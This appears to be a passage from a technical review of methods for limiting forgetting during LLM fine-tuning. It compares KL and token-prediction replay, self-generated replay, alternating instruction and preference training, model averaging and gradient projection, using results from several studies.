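Temperature scaling and merging repair a model after training, whereas replay works during training by penalising changes in how the model predicts old text. How much replay preserves depends on how developers measure those changes and where the text comes from. Some combinations can make a model forget more than it would have without replay.

### The replay loss and its two forms

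Replay adds a second term to the loss that developers minimise:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the loss on old text, and the weight $\lambda$ balances the two. InstructGPT's PPO-ptx follows this pattern by mixing pretraining text into RLHF.

The replay loss can take two forms. Let $x$ be a piece of old text, $x_t$ its token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ everything before that token:

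$$L_{\text{token}}=-\mathbb{E}_x\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),\qquad L_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_t\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big]$$

One replay loss is ordinary token prediction, as in pretraining. Another compares the new model's predictions with those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before the new training, over every possible next token. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, this second loss is computed on whatever old text the developers supply.

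If the old model wrote the text itself, the two forms agree on average, as Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, point out. The KL divergence over whole texts splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi_\theta(x)]$$

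Training can't change the first part, because it depends only on the frozen model. The second part, including its minus sign, is the token-prediction loss. Both forms therefore have the same gradient when averaged over enough text.

The two can differ a lot in a small batch. Suppose the old model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%, and the new training has not yet changed this. The KL loss and its gradient are then zero. Token prediction, however, treats whichever word the old model wrote as the only right one. A sample with "Canberra" raises the score of "Canberra" by 0.4 times the step size, and a sample with "Sydney" lowers the score of "Canberra" by 0.6 times the step size. Over many samples these changes cancel, since $0.6\times0.4=0.4\times0.6$, but each small batch still moves the model even though there is nothing to correct.

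When someone other than the model wrote the text, the two forms no longer serve the same purpose. Token prediction pulls the model towards the way that text is written, while the KL form only keeps the model's predictions about it as they were.

### Real and self-generated text

Marek and colleagues tested replay mostly on small models that they had pretrained themselves. All the new training was supervised next-token training, not preference training.

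In one experiment, a model with two million parameters learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding while keeping only the last three digits of the sum. Without replay, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. When the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it for replay, the forgetting was eliminated without storing any old data. Robins had to feed random inputs to his network in 1995, but a language model can generate the inputs as well as the answers. The examples generated in this experiment looked exactly like the original training data.

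A more realistic test took a 205-million-parameter model pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and trained it repeatedly on 10 million tokens of maths text, with $\lambda=10$ for replay. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the maths but damaged its predictions on web text. KL replay caused the least forgetting, and text sampled from the model worked as well for replay as the real pretraining data. Replay with a token-prediction loss was only slightly worse than KL replay.

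LoRA limits how much training can change a model, but it does not determine which old predictions are preserved. Models trained with it learned less maths than fully fine-tuned models and also forgot more. Thede and colleagues had found that LoRA preserved more old ability at lower ranks, so its effect evidently depends on the setting.

Self-generated text has to resemble the text on which developers want to preserve the model's predictions. Marek and colleagues began each sampled sequence with a label for the dataset it should imitate. They explain that a generic opening marker would not have indicated which dataset to imitate, so the model's measured loss on the pretraining text would have risen even if the model had forgotten nothing.

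### Teaching Llama a hardware language

Self-generated replay is harder with chat models. Developers usually train them to write answers, not prompts, so they may be unable to write realistic user messages. Nobody has a list of prompts that covers everything in their pretraining data, either.

Marek and colleagues got around this for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by giving it only the marker that opens a document in pretraining, with no chat formatting. The model then wrote text like its pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, a history of the Cinderella story, and the first lines of a Python program. Instruction tuning had not removed this behaviour, though ordinary chat prompts would rarely bring it out.

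The researchers trained a Llama model on about 200,000 examples to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they compared replaying text generated by the model with replaying Olmo 3's pretraining data as a substitute.

| Replay text | KL form | Token prediction |
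|---|---|---|
| Written by Llama | Almost no forgetting | Less effective than KL |
| Olmo 3's pretraining data | Almost no forgetting | More forgetting than without replay |

The substitute text was harmful only under token prediction. Marek and colleagues suggest that this loss made Llama learn Olmo's data as a second new task on top of Verilog. The KL loss only penalized changes in Llama's predictions on the same documents. Developers without the original data can therefore use someone else's text if they train the model to match the old model's probabilities on it. On Llama's own text, the two losses have the same gradient on average, so the researchers attribute the gap there to small batches and the noise of token prediction.

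This is the only experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* on a model with a billion parameters, and it measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests. The replayed text looked like documents, not conversations. Preserving Llama's predictions on such text may help it keep its knowledge, but the experiment did not measure whether the model refused the same requests afterwards or gave equally varied answers.

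The frozen copy was the chat model, so replay could not restore anything Llama had already lost during its own instruction and preference training, unless that training had only hidden it and the replayed text brought it out.

### Limits from capacity and learning rate

Replay can't help if a model has no room for both old and new knowledge. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with six million parameters could hold at most three megabytes.

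Two pretrained models were trained on Spanish, with KL replay to protect their English. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without losing any English. The one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, about 100 billion tokens in all, could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. With strong replay, small or heavily trained models sometimes failed to reach the target for Spanish even after 100 passes through the data.

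Among models that performed equally well before fine-tuning, larger ones forgot less, but adding replay reduced forgetting much more than adding parameters did. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, which is far closer to the ratio for the model with spare capacity. Some small released models were trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, and they are the most likely to reach this capacity limit.

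Lower learning rates, which make each training step smaller, caused less forgetting both with and without replay. But at low rates, halving the step size doubles the number of steps needed to reach the target. Replay let Marek and colleagues use large steps and reach the target quickly while forgetting little. For these speed tests, they mixed old and new text in the same batch and trained on both with token prediction. Pretraining with a high learning rate also made models forget less later.

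Applying these results to preference fine-tuning is an inference. The replay term does not depend on the form of the new loss, so it should also keep a model's predictions on old text stable during DPO or RLHF. Limited capacity may be less of a problem in preference fine-tuning, because a judgement about which of two answers is better carries at most one bit. The judgements in the 126,000 preference pairs that Thede and colleagues assembled for each field therefore carry at most 126,000 bits, while a seven-billion-parameter model could store at least 14 billion. But DPO can also teach a model some of the content of the preferred answers, which takes more capacity.

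The right replay weight $\lambda$ is harder to transfer. DPO's updates shrink during training and RLHF's may not, so a value that works for Verilog could be too low for one method and too high for the other.

### Replay under forward and reverse KL

Old data can play different roles in supervised and reinforcement learning, according to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. In its simplified model, a share $\beta$ of the answers follows an old behaviour and the rest follows a new one:

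$$q_\beta(y)=\beta\,p_{\text{old}}(y)+(1-\beta)\,p_{\text{new}}(y)$$

In supervised training, which minimises the forward KL divergence, the best $\beta$ simply equals the old share of the training data.

Replay preserves old behaviour only if the training data includes old examples. If developers train only on new examples but let a frozen copy of the old model supply a tenth of the output, training still drives $\beta$ to zero in the part that learns. The old behaviour then survives only in the tenth that the frozen copy supplies.

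Under token prediction, with a replay weight of $\lambda$, the fraction of answers that stay old is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which would be 91% for the weight of 10 used in the maths experiment. That would be far too high if old and new behaviour competed for the same prompts, but the prompt usually shows which one is appropriate. A model can write French when asked for a translation and still give polite advice when asked for advice. Two jokes in answer to the same request do compete, so replay can keep the old joke only if the model produces the new one less often.

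Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, so the best $\beta$ equals the old behaviour's share of the target, with or without replay. Training can still miss this value by chance, because it uses answers generated by the current model. Once the old behaviour is rare, a batch may contain no examples of it, and the update is then the same as if the target contained only the new behaviour.

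Replay prevents this by drawing a fraction $f$ of each batch from the old behaviour. The chance that a batch of $N$ answers contains none of it becomes

$$\big[(1-f)(1-\beta)\big]^N$$

With $\beta=0.01$ and 32 answers, the chance that none shows the old behaviour is 72% without replay and 2.5% when $f=0.1$. To keep the objective the same, training must weight each answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability in the mixed batch. If the two behaviours do not overlap, each old answer in this example has a weight of 0.09 and each new answer a weight of 1.11. No weight can exceed $1/(1-f)$, so a few unusual answers can't dominate an update.

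PPO-ptx doesn't reweight its old text in this way, and its extra term changes which model is best, as replay does in supervised training. This matters because the target in RLHF may include very little of the old behaviour. If the reward makes an old answer a million times less probable than an alternative, replay that leaves the objective unchanged will not restore it.

The old behaviour can also change in content while keeping its share. For bell-shaped distributions of equal width, reverse KL's pull on a correct old behaviour shrinks exponentially as the old and new behaviours move apart. One factor in the bound is $\exp(-\delta^2/8)$, where $\delta$ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. This factor falls from 0.61 at a distance of two to 0.01 at a distance of six. So even in theory, training protects an old skill less well when it closely resembles the new one.

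All of this assumes that the model can represent both behaviours. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen et al.), which introduced the two-behaviour model, also simulated a model that could represent only one at a time. By the time it had gained 0.9 on the new task, it had lost 0.64 on the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. Reverse KL had an advantage only when the model could represent both behaviours.

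The choice of training text may matter more than the direction of the divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training to fit a model to answers from another model trained with reinforcement learning. The resulting model matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between accuracy on the new task and forgetting, whereas supervised training on other data did worse.

### Alternating instruction and preference training

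Replay can also mix data from one stage of post-training into another. Fernando, Shen and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) by alternating between instruction tuning and DPO instead of completing them in sequence.

They argue that DPO's reference model can't prevent forgetting between the stages, because the instruction data and the preference data contain different prompts. They prove that, for some datasets, training in sequence stays a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two objectives, however long it continues. Alternating between the objectives shrinks that gap towards zero. The proof treats the language model as a single trainable layer on top of fixed features, so it is only a guide to what happens in a full network.

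One of their methods chooses at random, at each step, whether to train on an instruction example or a preference pair. The other regularly checks which loss is further from its best value and trains on that one. The table compares these methods with sequential training and with training on both losses at every step. All runs used Llama 3 8B with LoRA. The three figures in each cell are for runs that gave 25%, 50% and 75% of the weight to preferences. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answer to one from the preference dataset.

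| Method | MMLU (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 73.2, 72.8, 72.7 | 57.2, 65.6, 59.4 |
| Both losses at every step | 73.5, 73.4, 72.3 | 81.9, 84.2, 88.4 |
| Random alternation | 74.7, 72.7, 75.5 | 88.3, 85.8, 87.3 |
| Alternation by largest gap | 72.4, 73.4, 74.2 | 86.6, 86.1, 83.8 |

Alternation raised the win rate substantially in every setting. Fernando and colleagues also describe the MMLU gains as consistent, but each form of alternation scored below sequential training on MMLU in one of the three settings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that alternation preserves what the model learned from preference training, but weak evidence that it preserves general knowledge.

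In experiments on a smaller model, Pythia-1B, DPO came first and instruction tuning second, the order developers use when they adapt a finished chat model to new data. This left the model biased towards the instruction data even after five times as much DPO. Alternating between the two added almost no running time, whereas computing both losses at every step added more than 50%.

### A speech model that needed replay

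The clearest case of preference training failing without replay comes from speech. In *EMPDPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a text-to-speech model to stress a chosen word, as in "She *called* today", which implies that she didn't send a message. After supervised training on marked words, they ran DPO on 5,171 pairs of recordings the model had generated. An automatic detector decided which recording in each pair stressed the word better.

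The model is a diffusion model, which generates audio by gradually removing noise. The probability it assigns to a recording is hard to compute, so DPO compares how accurately it removes noise from the preferred and rejected recordings. Without replay, its errors on both rose sharply after about 2,000 steps, and the final model couldn't produce intelligible speech. The researchers suspect this happened because DPO constrains only the difference between the two errors, so both can grow together. In *ECHO*, a text model collapsed under a ranking loss with the same weakness, although standard DPO did not cause that collapse.

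To prevent the failure, Chen, Wang and colleagues added the model's original noise-removal loss on extra recordings and gave the DPO loss a weight of 0.1. For the extra recordings, they compared the real speech from supervised training with the preferred recordings from the DPO pairs.

| Version | Gain in stress on the chosen word | Loudness (LUFS) | Predicted quality (NISQA, 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
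| Before DPO | 0.069 | −19.7 | 4.42 |
| DPO with real speech | 0.136 | −19.6 | 4.34 |
| DPO with preferred recordings | 0.136 | −14.0 | 3.74 |

Both kinds of replay kept speech intelligible and allowed the same gain in stress. But replaying the preferred recordings made the output 5.7 decibels louder and clearly lowered its predicted quality, a drop that a second automatic measure, of naturalness, did not show. In listening tests, 364 people rated the real-speech version about as natural as the original model.

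This result probably differs from that of Marek and colleagues, who found self-generated text as good as real data, because of how the replay data was selected. Marek and colleagues replayed whatever the old model produced. The preferred recordings were each the best of five attempts according to the detector, so they were already a biased sample of the old model's speech. Replaying them would reinforce the stress and anything else they had in common, perhaps including loudness. The preferred answers in a text dataset also share traits, such as length and politeness, which replay could strengthen.

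### Replaying different ways to solve a problem

The selection can also favour variety. In *ELITEREPLAY*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) used replay to keep reinforcement learning from reducing a model to one way of solving each problem. They trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base with GRPO to turn questions into SQL database queries. A program ran each query and checked the result, so the reward involved no preferences.

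Before training, the researchers built an archive of correct queries for 1,000 of the 5,000 training questions. The base model supplied some ordinary solutions, and a second language model sorted them by approach and suggested other approaches. The base model then tried the missing approaches. A new correct query entered the archive if it filled an empty category or was shorter than the one already in its category. During GRPO, the replay loss was a token-prediction loss on this archive. It had a weight of 5%, and the reinforcement learning loss had 95%.

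On the BIRD test, the base model answered 25.3% of questions correctly on a single attempt and 73.6% in at least one of 128 attempts (pass@128). GRPO with the archive raised single-attempt accuracy to 52.5%. The table shows how the variants affected pass@128 and the average number of structurally different correct queries among the 128 attempts.

| Training | Pass@128 | Different correct queries |
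|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| Supervised training on the archive, then GRPO | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary correct samples | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| GRPO with replay of the archive | 74.8% | 9.1 |

Most of the benefit came from replay itself. Replaying ordinary correct samples from the base model gave a slightly higher pass@128 than replaying the archive, and about 70% of the archive's gain in distinct queries. The archive added approaches that the base model seldom used, which a random sample would mostly miss.

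In the second row, teaching the model varied solutions before GRPO did not make its final answers more varied, because GRPO removed the added variety. Replay had to continue throughout GRPO to preserve it.

Moussa and colleagues also counted how many of the base model's correct strategies the trained model still produced. With the archive, it produced 62% of them on BIRD and 60% on Spider, a test with unfamiliar databases. Four methods without the archive kept between 30% and 39%. These figures probably overstate the losses, because even an unchanged model would miss some of its own rare strategies in a fresh set of 128 samples.

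One of those four methods, by Li, Zhou and colleagues, also uses forward KL to hold the model to its old behaviour, but only on questions that the base model solved reliably. Its pass@128 was no better than GRPO's. Pass@128 depends largely on questions that the model solves only once in many attempts, and replaying easy questions may do little to preserve those rare successes.

The variety that replay retained was useful when a question had two meanings. For example, "employees of a department" could mean the current staff or everyone who has ever worked there. In 128 attempts, the base model found correct queries for both meanings of 37.0% of such questions. GRPO alone reduced this to 4.2%, but with replay of the archive it fell only to 27.0%.

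The archive contained only database queries, yet the model also got better at maths. Its single-attempt accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 28.3% to 35.5%, while three of the methods without the archive ended below the base model. Moussa and colleagues suggest that replay may reduce forgetting in unrelated subjects, but retention alone can't explain a score seven points above the base model's.

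Doing the same for preference fine-tuning would require a way to decide which answers belong in the archive. A database query can be judged by whether it returns the right rows. For advice or poetry, a reward model could select the answers, but its biases would then affect the archive as well as the training.

### Replay in current training pipelines

Developers also use replay before preference training, when they add new knowledge to a base model. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, trained Llama-type models on several languages in turn, with 100 billion tokens for each. Replay made learning more stable and prevented forgetting across model sizes. Replaying a small share of old text used computing power more efficiently than enlarging the model, but enlarging the model was more efficient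 than replaying a larger share.

Another approach is to avoid a sharp change of data. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares a separate stage of specialised training after pretraining with mixtures that include the specialised data throughout. Before any reinforcement learning, the mixed models had an average loss on pretraining text of 2.537 to 2.540, against 2.537 for a model trained on pretraining text alone. Their average benchmark scores were within 0.52 points of that model's. At every setting tested, the separate stage increased the loss and lowered the average score, though not every individual benchmark score fell. Olmo 3's developers used an intermediate approach, adding some instructions to a late stage of pretraining.

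These methods protect the model before preference fine-tuning but do nothing during it. GRPO's effect on the varied queries suggests that the benefit of early exposure can wear off. PPO-ptx and a later experiment by Lin and colleagues used replay during RLHF.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) first teaches a model new stories through continued pretraining, with a replay rate of 0.1 and a billion tokens from RedPajama, an open pretraining dataset, and then applies supervised training and GRPO. The paper tests each checkpoint on MMLU to check that continued pretraining has not caused catastrophic forgetting. This test would detect a broad loss of knowledge but could easily miss the loss of narrower answers.

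## How replay compares with model averaging and other limits on change

Replay requires old text, or a substitute for it, and extra training. Model averaging, which mixes a model's weights from before and after training, requires neither. Lin and colleagues compared the two in 2023, and averaging did better on two of three groups of tests. Their models are small and old now, and later studies have had less success with averaging.

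### Rising reward and falling scores

Lin and colleagues chose the base model OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data is public, which let them test replay. They instruction-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then trained it on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

Their main method was rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the language model writes 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the best answer to each, and the language model trains on those answers by ordinary next-token prediction. Preferences affect the training only through the choice of answers. The researchers also ran PPO and DPO.

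The study measured the alignment tax as the drop in scores from the instruction-tuned model on commonsense and exam questions, reading comprehension, and French-to-English translation. As training raised the reward, the reading and translation scores kept falling. The commonsense scores rose at first and fell later, so a developer who stopped early and tested only common sense would have missed the tax.

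### Averaging and its rivals

The averaged model has weights

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

where $\theta_0$ is the instruction-tuned model and $\theta$ is the model after preference training. Here $\alpha$ is the share of the newer model. Harmon and colleagues use the same letter for the share of the older one, so their 0.8 is 0.2 here.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with several other ways to limit change:

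- stopping the training early
- penalising the distance between the new weights and the old ones
- LoRA
- penalising differences between the two models' outputs
- a moving average of the weights during training

All of these methods reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. To compare them, the researchers ran each method at several settings and plotted the reward against the old scores. At a given reward, model averaging preserved more of the old scores than nearly all the other methods.

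The comparison gives averaging a slight advantage. Every value of $\alpha$ reuses the same trained model, so trying another takes almost no extra compute, whereas each new penalty strength needs a new training run. The researchers tried only three strengths for the penalty on outputs and five for each penalty on weights.

They tested the KL penalty separately, with PPO, at strengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Stronger penalties prevented some of the forgetting, but model averaging gave a much better trade-off. This agrees with what Ouyang and colleagues found when they raised the penalty for InstructGPT. Penalties below 0.05 were unusable because the model collapsed before reaching its highest reward, suddenly refusing prompts or answering in incomplete sentences.

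### The replay test

Lin and colleagues tested replay by mixing randomly chosen pretraining text into the alignment data. The amount of pretraining text ranged from a quarter to four times the amount of alignment data. Replay did better than model averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation.

They suggest that even the largest replay set was too small. They put it at about 400 million tokens, or 0.03% of the 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining data. Elsewhere they give 400 million as the size of the alignment data, which would make the largest replay set 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.13%. Either way, some skills may hardly have appeared in it. If documents average 1,000 tokens and one in 100,000 uses a particular skill, the pretraining data would contain 12,000 such documents, but a random 400 million tokens would contain about four.

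That is plausible for rare skills, but the test also put replay at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the replay loss was ordinary token prediction, and Marek and colleagues later found that matching the old model's probabilities prevents more forgetting. Second, the replayed text came from pretraining, but the alignment tax was measured from the instruction-tuned model, so replay pulled the model towards text like its pretraining data while averaging pulled it towards the baseline model itself. A fairer test of replay would have trained the model to match the instruction-tuned model's predictions on the same text.

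### Different ratios for different layers

Lin and colleagues explain the success of averaging with a simple classifier. Suppose two models each rely on $n$ clues, any of which may fail, and have $n_o$ of them in common. If their tasks have the same possible answers, the averaged model performs as if it had

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{2n^2}{n+n_o}$$

clues. With 20 clues each, that is 40 if none are shared, about 27 if ten are shared, and 20 if all are, in which case averaging gains nothing. If the tasks have no possible answers in common, averaging doesn't help with either.

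The argument extends from this classifier to a language model by analogy. Early layers do basic work, such as representing words, that both chat and translation depend on. The two tasks look more alike in those layers, so averaging should help most there.

The researchers split the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the others as they were after preference training. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the reward and the scores on the old tasks, and the same pattern appeared with PPO and DPO. This is the paper's most interesting result, because limiting change usually lowers the reward somewhat.

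It led them to a method with a separate ratio for each block:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}^{[k]}=(1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_0^{[k]}+\alpha_k\,\theta^{[k]}$$

Developers fix the mean of the averaging ratios, which roughly sets how much the model forgets, then choose the individual ratios that give the highest probability to about 2,000 high-reward answers written by the aligned model. The method needs no data from the old tasks, and it consistently beat using a single ratio. With six or nine blocks instead of three, the reward rose further but reading comprehension fell, probably because the extra ratios overfitted the reward.

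When the researchers chose a ratio for each layer using an old task, reading comprehension, the result did little to preserve common sense. Replay has a similar limitation because it best protects the abilities its data covers.

They also tried the three-block method on two released chat models with seven billion parameters. For Zephyr-7B-β, which its developers had trained with DPO, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. Most gains were smaller for a version of Zephyr based on Gemma, whose win rate rose from 11.3% to 11.5%.

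These tests used an averaging ratio of 0.2, which Lin and colleagues recommend in general. Under their formula, the averaged model is four-fifths the old model and one-fifth the fully trained one. If a judge still rates it as good as or better than the fully trained model, preference training probably moved the weights further than it needed to.

### Gradient projection

Averaging limits the total change after training. Gradient projection, which Sun and colleagues used in the safety experiments described earlier, works on the direction of each update as training proceeds. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new loss and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient on a few examples of an old ability. With one old ability, the corrected gradient is

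$$\tilde g=g-\frac{\langle g,g_{\text{old}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{old}}$$

The result is at right angles to $g_{\text{old}}$, so a small step along it leaves the old loss almost unchanged.

The formula also shows that projection amounts to replay with a weight that changes at every step to keep the old loss constant. Replay with weight $\lambda$ updates the model along $g+\lambda g_{\text{old}}$, and projection does the same with $\lambda=-\langle g,g_{\text{old}}\rangle/\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2$. When the two gradients have a positive inner product, this weight is negative, and projection removes an improvement in the old ability that plain training would have produced.

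For a model with three weights, let the safety gradient be $(1,-2,3)$ and the truthfulness gradient $(1,1,0)$. Their dot product is $-1$, so training without replay would make truthfulness worse. The replay weight is 0.5, and the corrected gradient is $(1.5,-1.5,3)$, whose dot product with the truthfulness gradient is zero.

Protecting a second ability takes more care. If the helpfulness gradient is $(1,0,0)$, removing that part as well leaves $(0,-1.5,3)$, which conflicts with truthfulness again. Sun and colleagues therefore make the old gradients perpendicular before using them:

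1. They compute one gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 examples of truthful ones.
2. They scale the first to length one, which gives $u_1$.
3. They subtract from the second gradient its part along $u_1$ and scale what remains to length one, which gives $u_2$.
4. They update the model with $\tilde g=g-\langle g,u_1\rangle u_1-\langle g,u_2\rangle u_2$.
5. They recompute the old gradients every 5 steps in DPO, or every 30 in supervised training, because the directions go out of date as the weights change.

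In the example, $u_1$ is $(1,0,0)$, $u_2$ is $(0,1,0)$, and the corrected gradient is $(0,0,3)$. Sun and colleagues prove that this is the fastest way to reduce the safety loss among directions that leave both old losses unchanged. The guarantee holds only for very small steps and only for the losses on the chosen examples.

### Projection compared with merging, LoRA and mixed data

The table shows Sun and colleagues' results from running DPO on safety data with each remedy. StrongReject measures resistance to two kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

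| Training | Llama, StrongReject | Llama, IFEval | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 44.8 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| DPO, then merging | 73.2 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 50.1 |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.4 | 59.0 | 69.6 | 69.0 |
| DPO with general data | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.4 | 46.9 |
| DPO with projection | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 72.6 |

Projection has the best balance here. Merging recovered about 85% of what Llama had lost on IFEval but gave up about 60% of the safety gain. The choice was less clear when supervised training came before DPO, because merging then left Llama with a higher IFEval score than projection did (62.1 against 57.7) but a lower StrongReject score (83.3 against 94.5).

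Adding general data almost cancelled the safety training, but this is a poor test of replay because the data was not text from either model's earlier training. It consisted of 10,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chat answers. Training a model to prefer the most helpful answers could easily counteract training it to refuse.

The individual benchmark scores are better evidence than the average percentage change over all ten, which Sun and colleagues use to summarise their results but warn against relying on alone. For Llama after both stages of training, projection raised this average from 19.7% to 33.0%, but the gain depends on SimpleQA, on which Llama scored 0.3 without projection and 3.3 with it. Without SimpleQA, the average is slightly higher for plain training (31.4%) than for projection (28.6%).

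It is also unclear what the old gradients protect. In supervised training on Qwen, using 200 maths problems as the only reference examples raised the SimpleQA score from 0.8 to 3.4, almost as much as using examples of truthful answers. Helpfulness examples raised it only to 1.2. Maths problems contain none of the facts in SimpleQA, so the method may be preserving the tendency to give a definite answer as much as the knowledge.

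Projection adds less training time than mixing in general data. Plain supervised training took 1 hour 49 minutes, compared with 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in. In DPO, as few as 50 examples per ability gave similar results on most tests. Developers still have to decide which abilities to protect and find examples of them, as they would for replay.

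### Why later studies disagree about merging

Merging a fine-tuned model back towards its earlier version is common but has been studied less systematically, according to *Model Merging* (2026). *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) cites many papers in which merging reduced forgetting. However, Harmon and colleagues found merging unreliable, and Thede and colleagues found that it preserved old abilities only by weakening new ones.

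The second finding barely conflicts with that of Lin and colleagues, who also saw the reward fall in their main comparison. They claim that averaging gives a better trade-off than other methods, not that it generally works without lowering the reward. Thede and colleagues compared averaging only with LoRA.

The failures that Harmon and colleagues report are harder to reconcile. They suggest that merging may work better with eight or more models than with two, but Lin and colleagues also merged only two. Their other suggestion, that the weights had moved too far apart, is more plausible. Lin and colleagues used low learning rates, which tend to keep weights close, but they don't report how far apart the weights were.

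The merging ratio also matters. When Harmon and colleagues merged OpenThinker with its starting model, a mix with 80% of the earlier model scored 67.3 on MMLU after correction for guessing, above both the earlier model (66.1) and the later one (60.0). A mix with 20% of the earlier model scored 62.6. A study that tried only one ratio could therefore have concluded either that merging recovers all of the lost score or that it recovers only part of it. For OpenThinker3, however, both ratios produced a broken model, so changing the ratio may not fix every merge.

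The stage of training may explain some of the disagreement. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) distinguishes the first round of alignment, which can make a model forget what it learned in pretraining, from later rounds, where the main problem is conflict between alignment goals. Lin and colleagues mostly studied a first round. Thede and colleagues and Sun and colleagues started from already aligned chat models, and in both studies merging removed much of what the new training had added.

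The researchers also measured different gains. A reward model mostly scores the general manner of an answer, which a fraction of the weight change may be enough to alter, while legal knowledge or resistance to a determined attacker may need nearly all of it. None of the researchers tested this explanation by training one model on all three and merging it at the same ratios.

The size of the model is a less likely reason, since Harmon and colleagues saw merging both succeed and fail at seven billion parameters.

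Averaging is a sensible first thing to try for preference fine-tuning because it takes little compute and needs no old data. Hu and colleagues found that it can also improve calibration. Developers would have to test the new behaviour as carefully as the old abilities, particularly if the training was meant to make the model safer. They could also combine the two methods, since replay is used during training and averaging afterwards.

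| Method | What it needs | What it constrains | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of pretraining text | Old text and extra training | Predictions on that text | RLHF on GPT-3 (1.3 to 175 billion parameters), rejection sampling on a 3-billion model |
| Self-generated replay | A frozen earlier model that can write suitable text | Predictions on the generated text | Supervised training, up to 1 billion |
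| KL penalty | A frozen earlier model | Answers to the new prompts | RLHF on GPT-3 and a 3-billion model |
| LoRA | No old data | The form and rank of the weight changes | Preference and supervised training, 3 to 14 billion |
| Model averaging | The weights from before and after training | Distance from the earlier weights | Preference training, 3 to 8 billion; supervised legal training, 8 to 14 billion; code and reasoning models, 7 billion |
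| Gradient projection | 50 to 200 examples of each old ability, with regular gradient calculations | Change in the loss on those examples, for small steps | Safety training with SFT and DPO, 0.5 to 8 billion |

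## Whether replay restores an ability or only its benchmark score

Replay keeps a model's behavior stable on the replayed text, and researchers then check the model with a few tests. If the tests resemble that text, the result can be masking, where replay restores the scores but leaves unmeasured changes in other abilities, calibration, diversity or internal representations.

### Masking and prevention

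Suppose preference fine-tuning makes a model name Sydney as Australia's capital, and the developers repeat the training with quiz text mixed in. The model now answers the quiz question with "Canberra", but it would get the same score whether replay prevented the loss or only taught it that quiz answer. If replay prevented the loss, the model also gets the capital right when it plans a trip or writes a letter. Otherwise, it may still tell a traveller to visit Sydney to see the national parliament.

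Comparing several measures can separate the two cases. Let $d_i$ be the amount by which measure $i$ gets worse without replay, and $d_i^{R}$ the amount with replay. The share of the damage that replay avoids is

$$\rho_i=1-\frac{d_i^{R}}{d_i}$$

If replay prevents the loss, $\rho_i$ is close to 1 on every measure, including those not used to design the replay. If replay masks the loss, $\rho_i$ is close to 1 on the usual tests but much lower on others. A low $\rho_i$ on every measure only means that the replay was too weak.

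Other remedies can hide a loss too. In their experiments with database queries, Moussa and colleagues also tested MaxRL, which gives hard questions more weight during reinforcement learning. The resulting model's pass@128 was 73.7%, almost the same as the base model's 73.6%, but it found only 6.2 structurally different correct queries per question, compared with 9.1 for the model trained with the replay archive.

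### Accuracy recovers before confidence does

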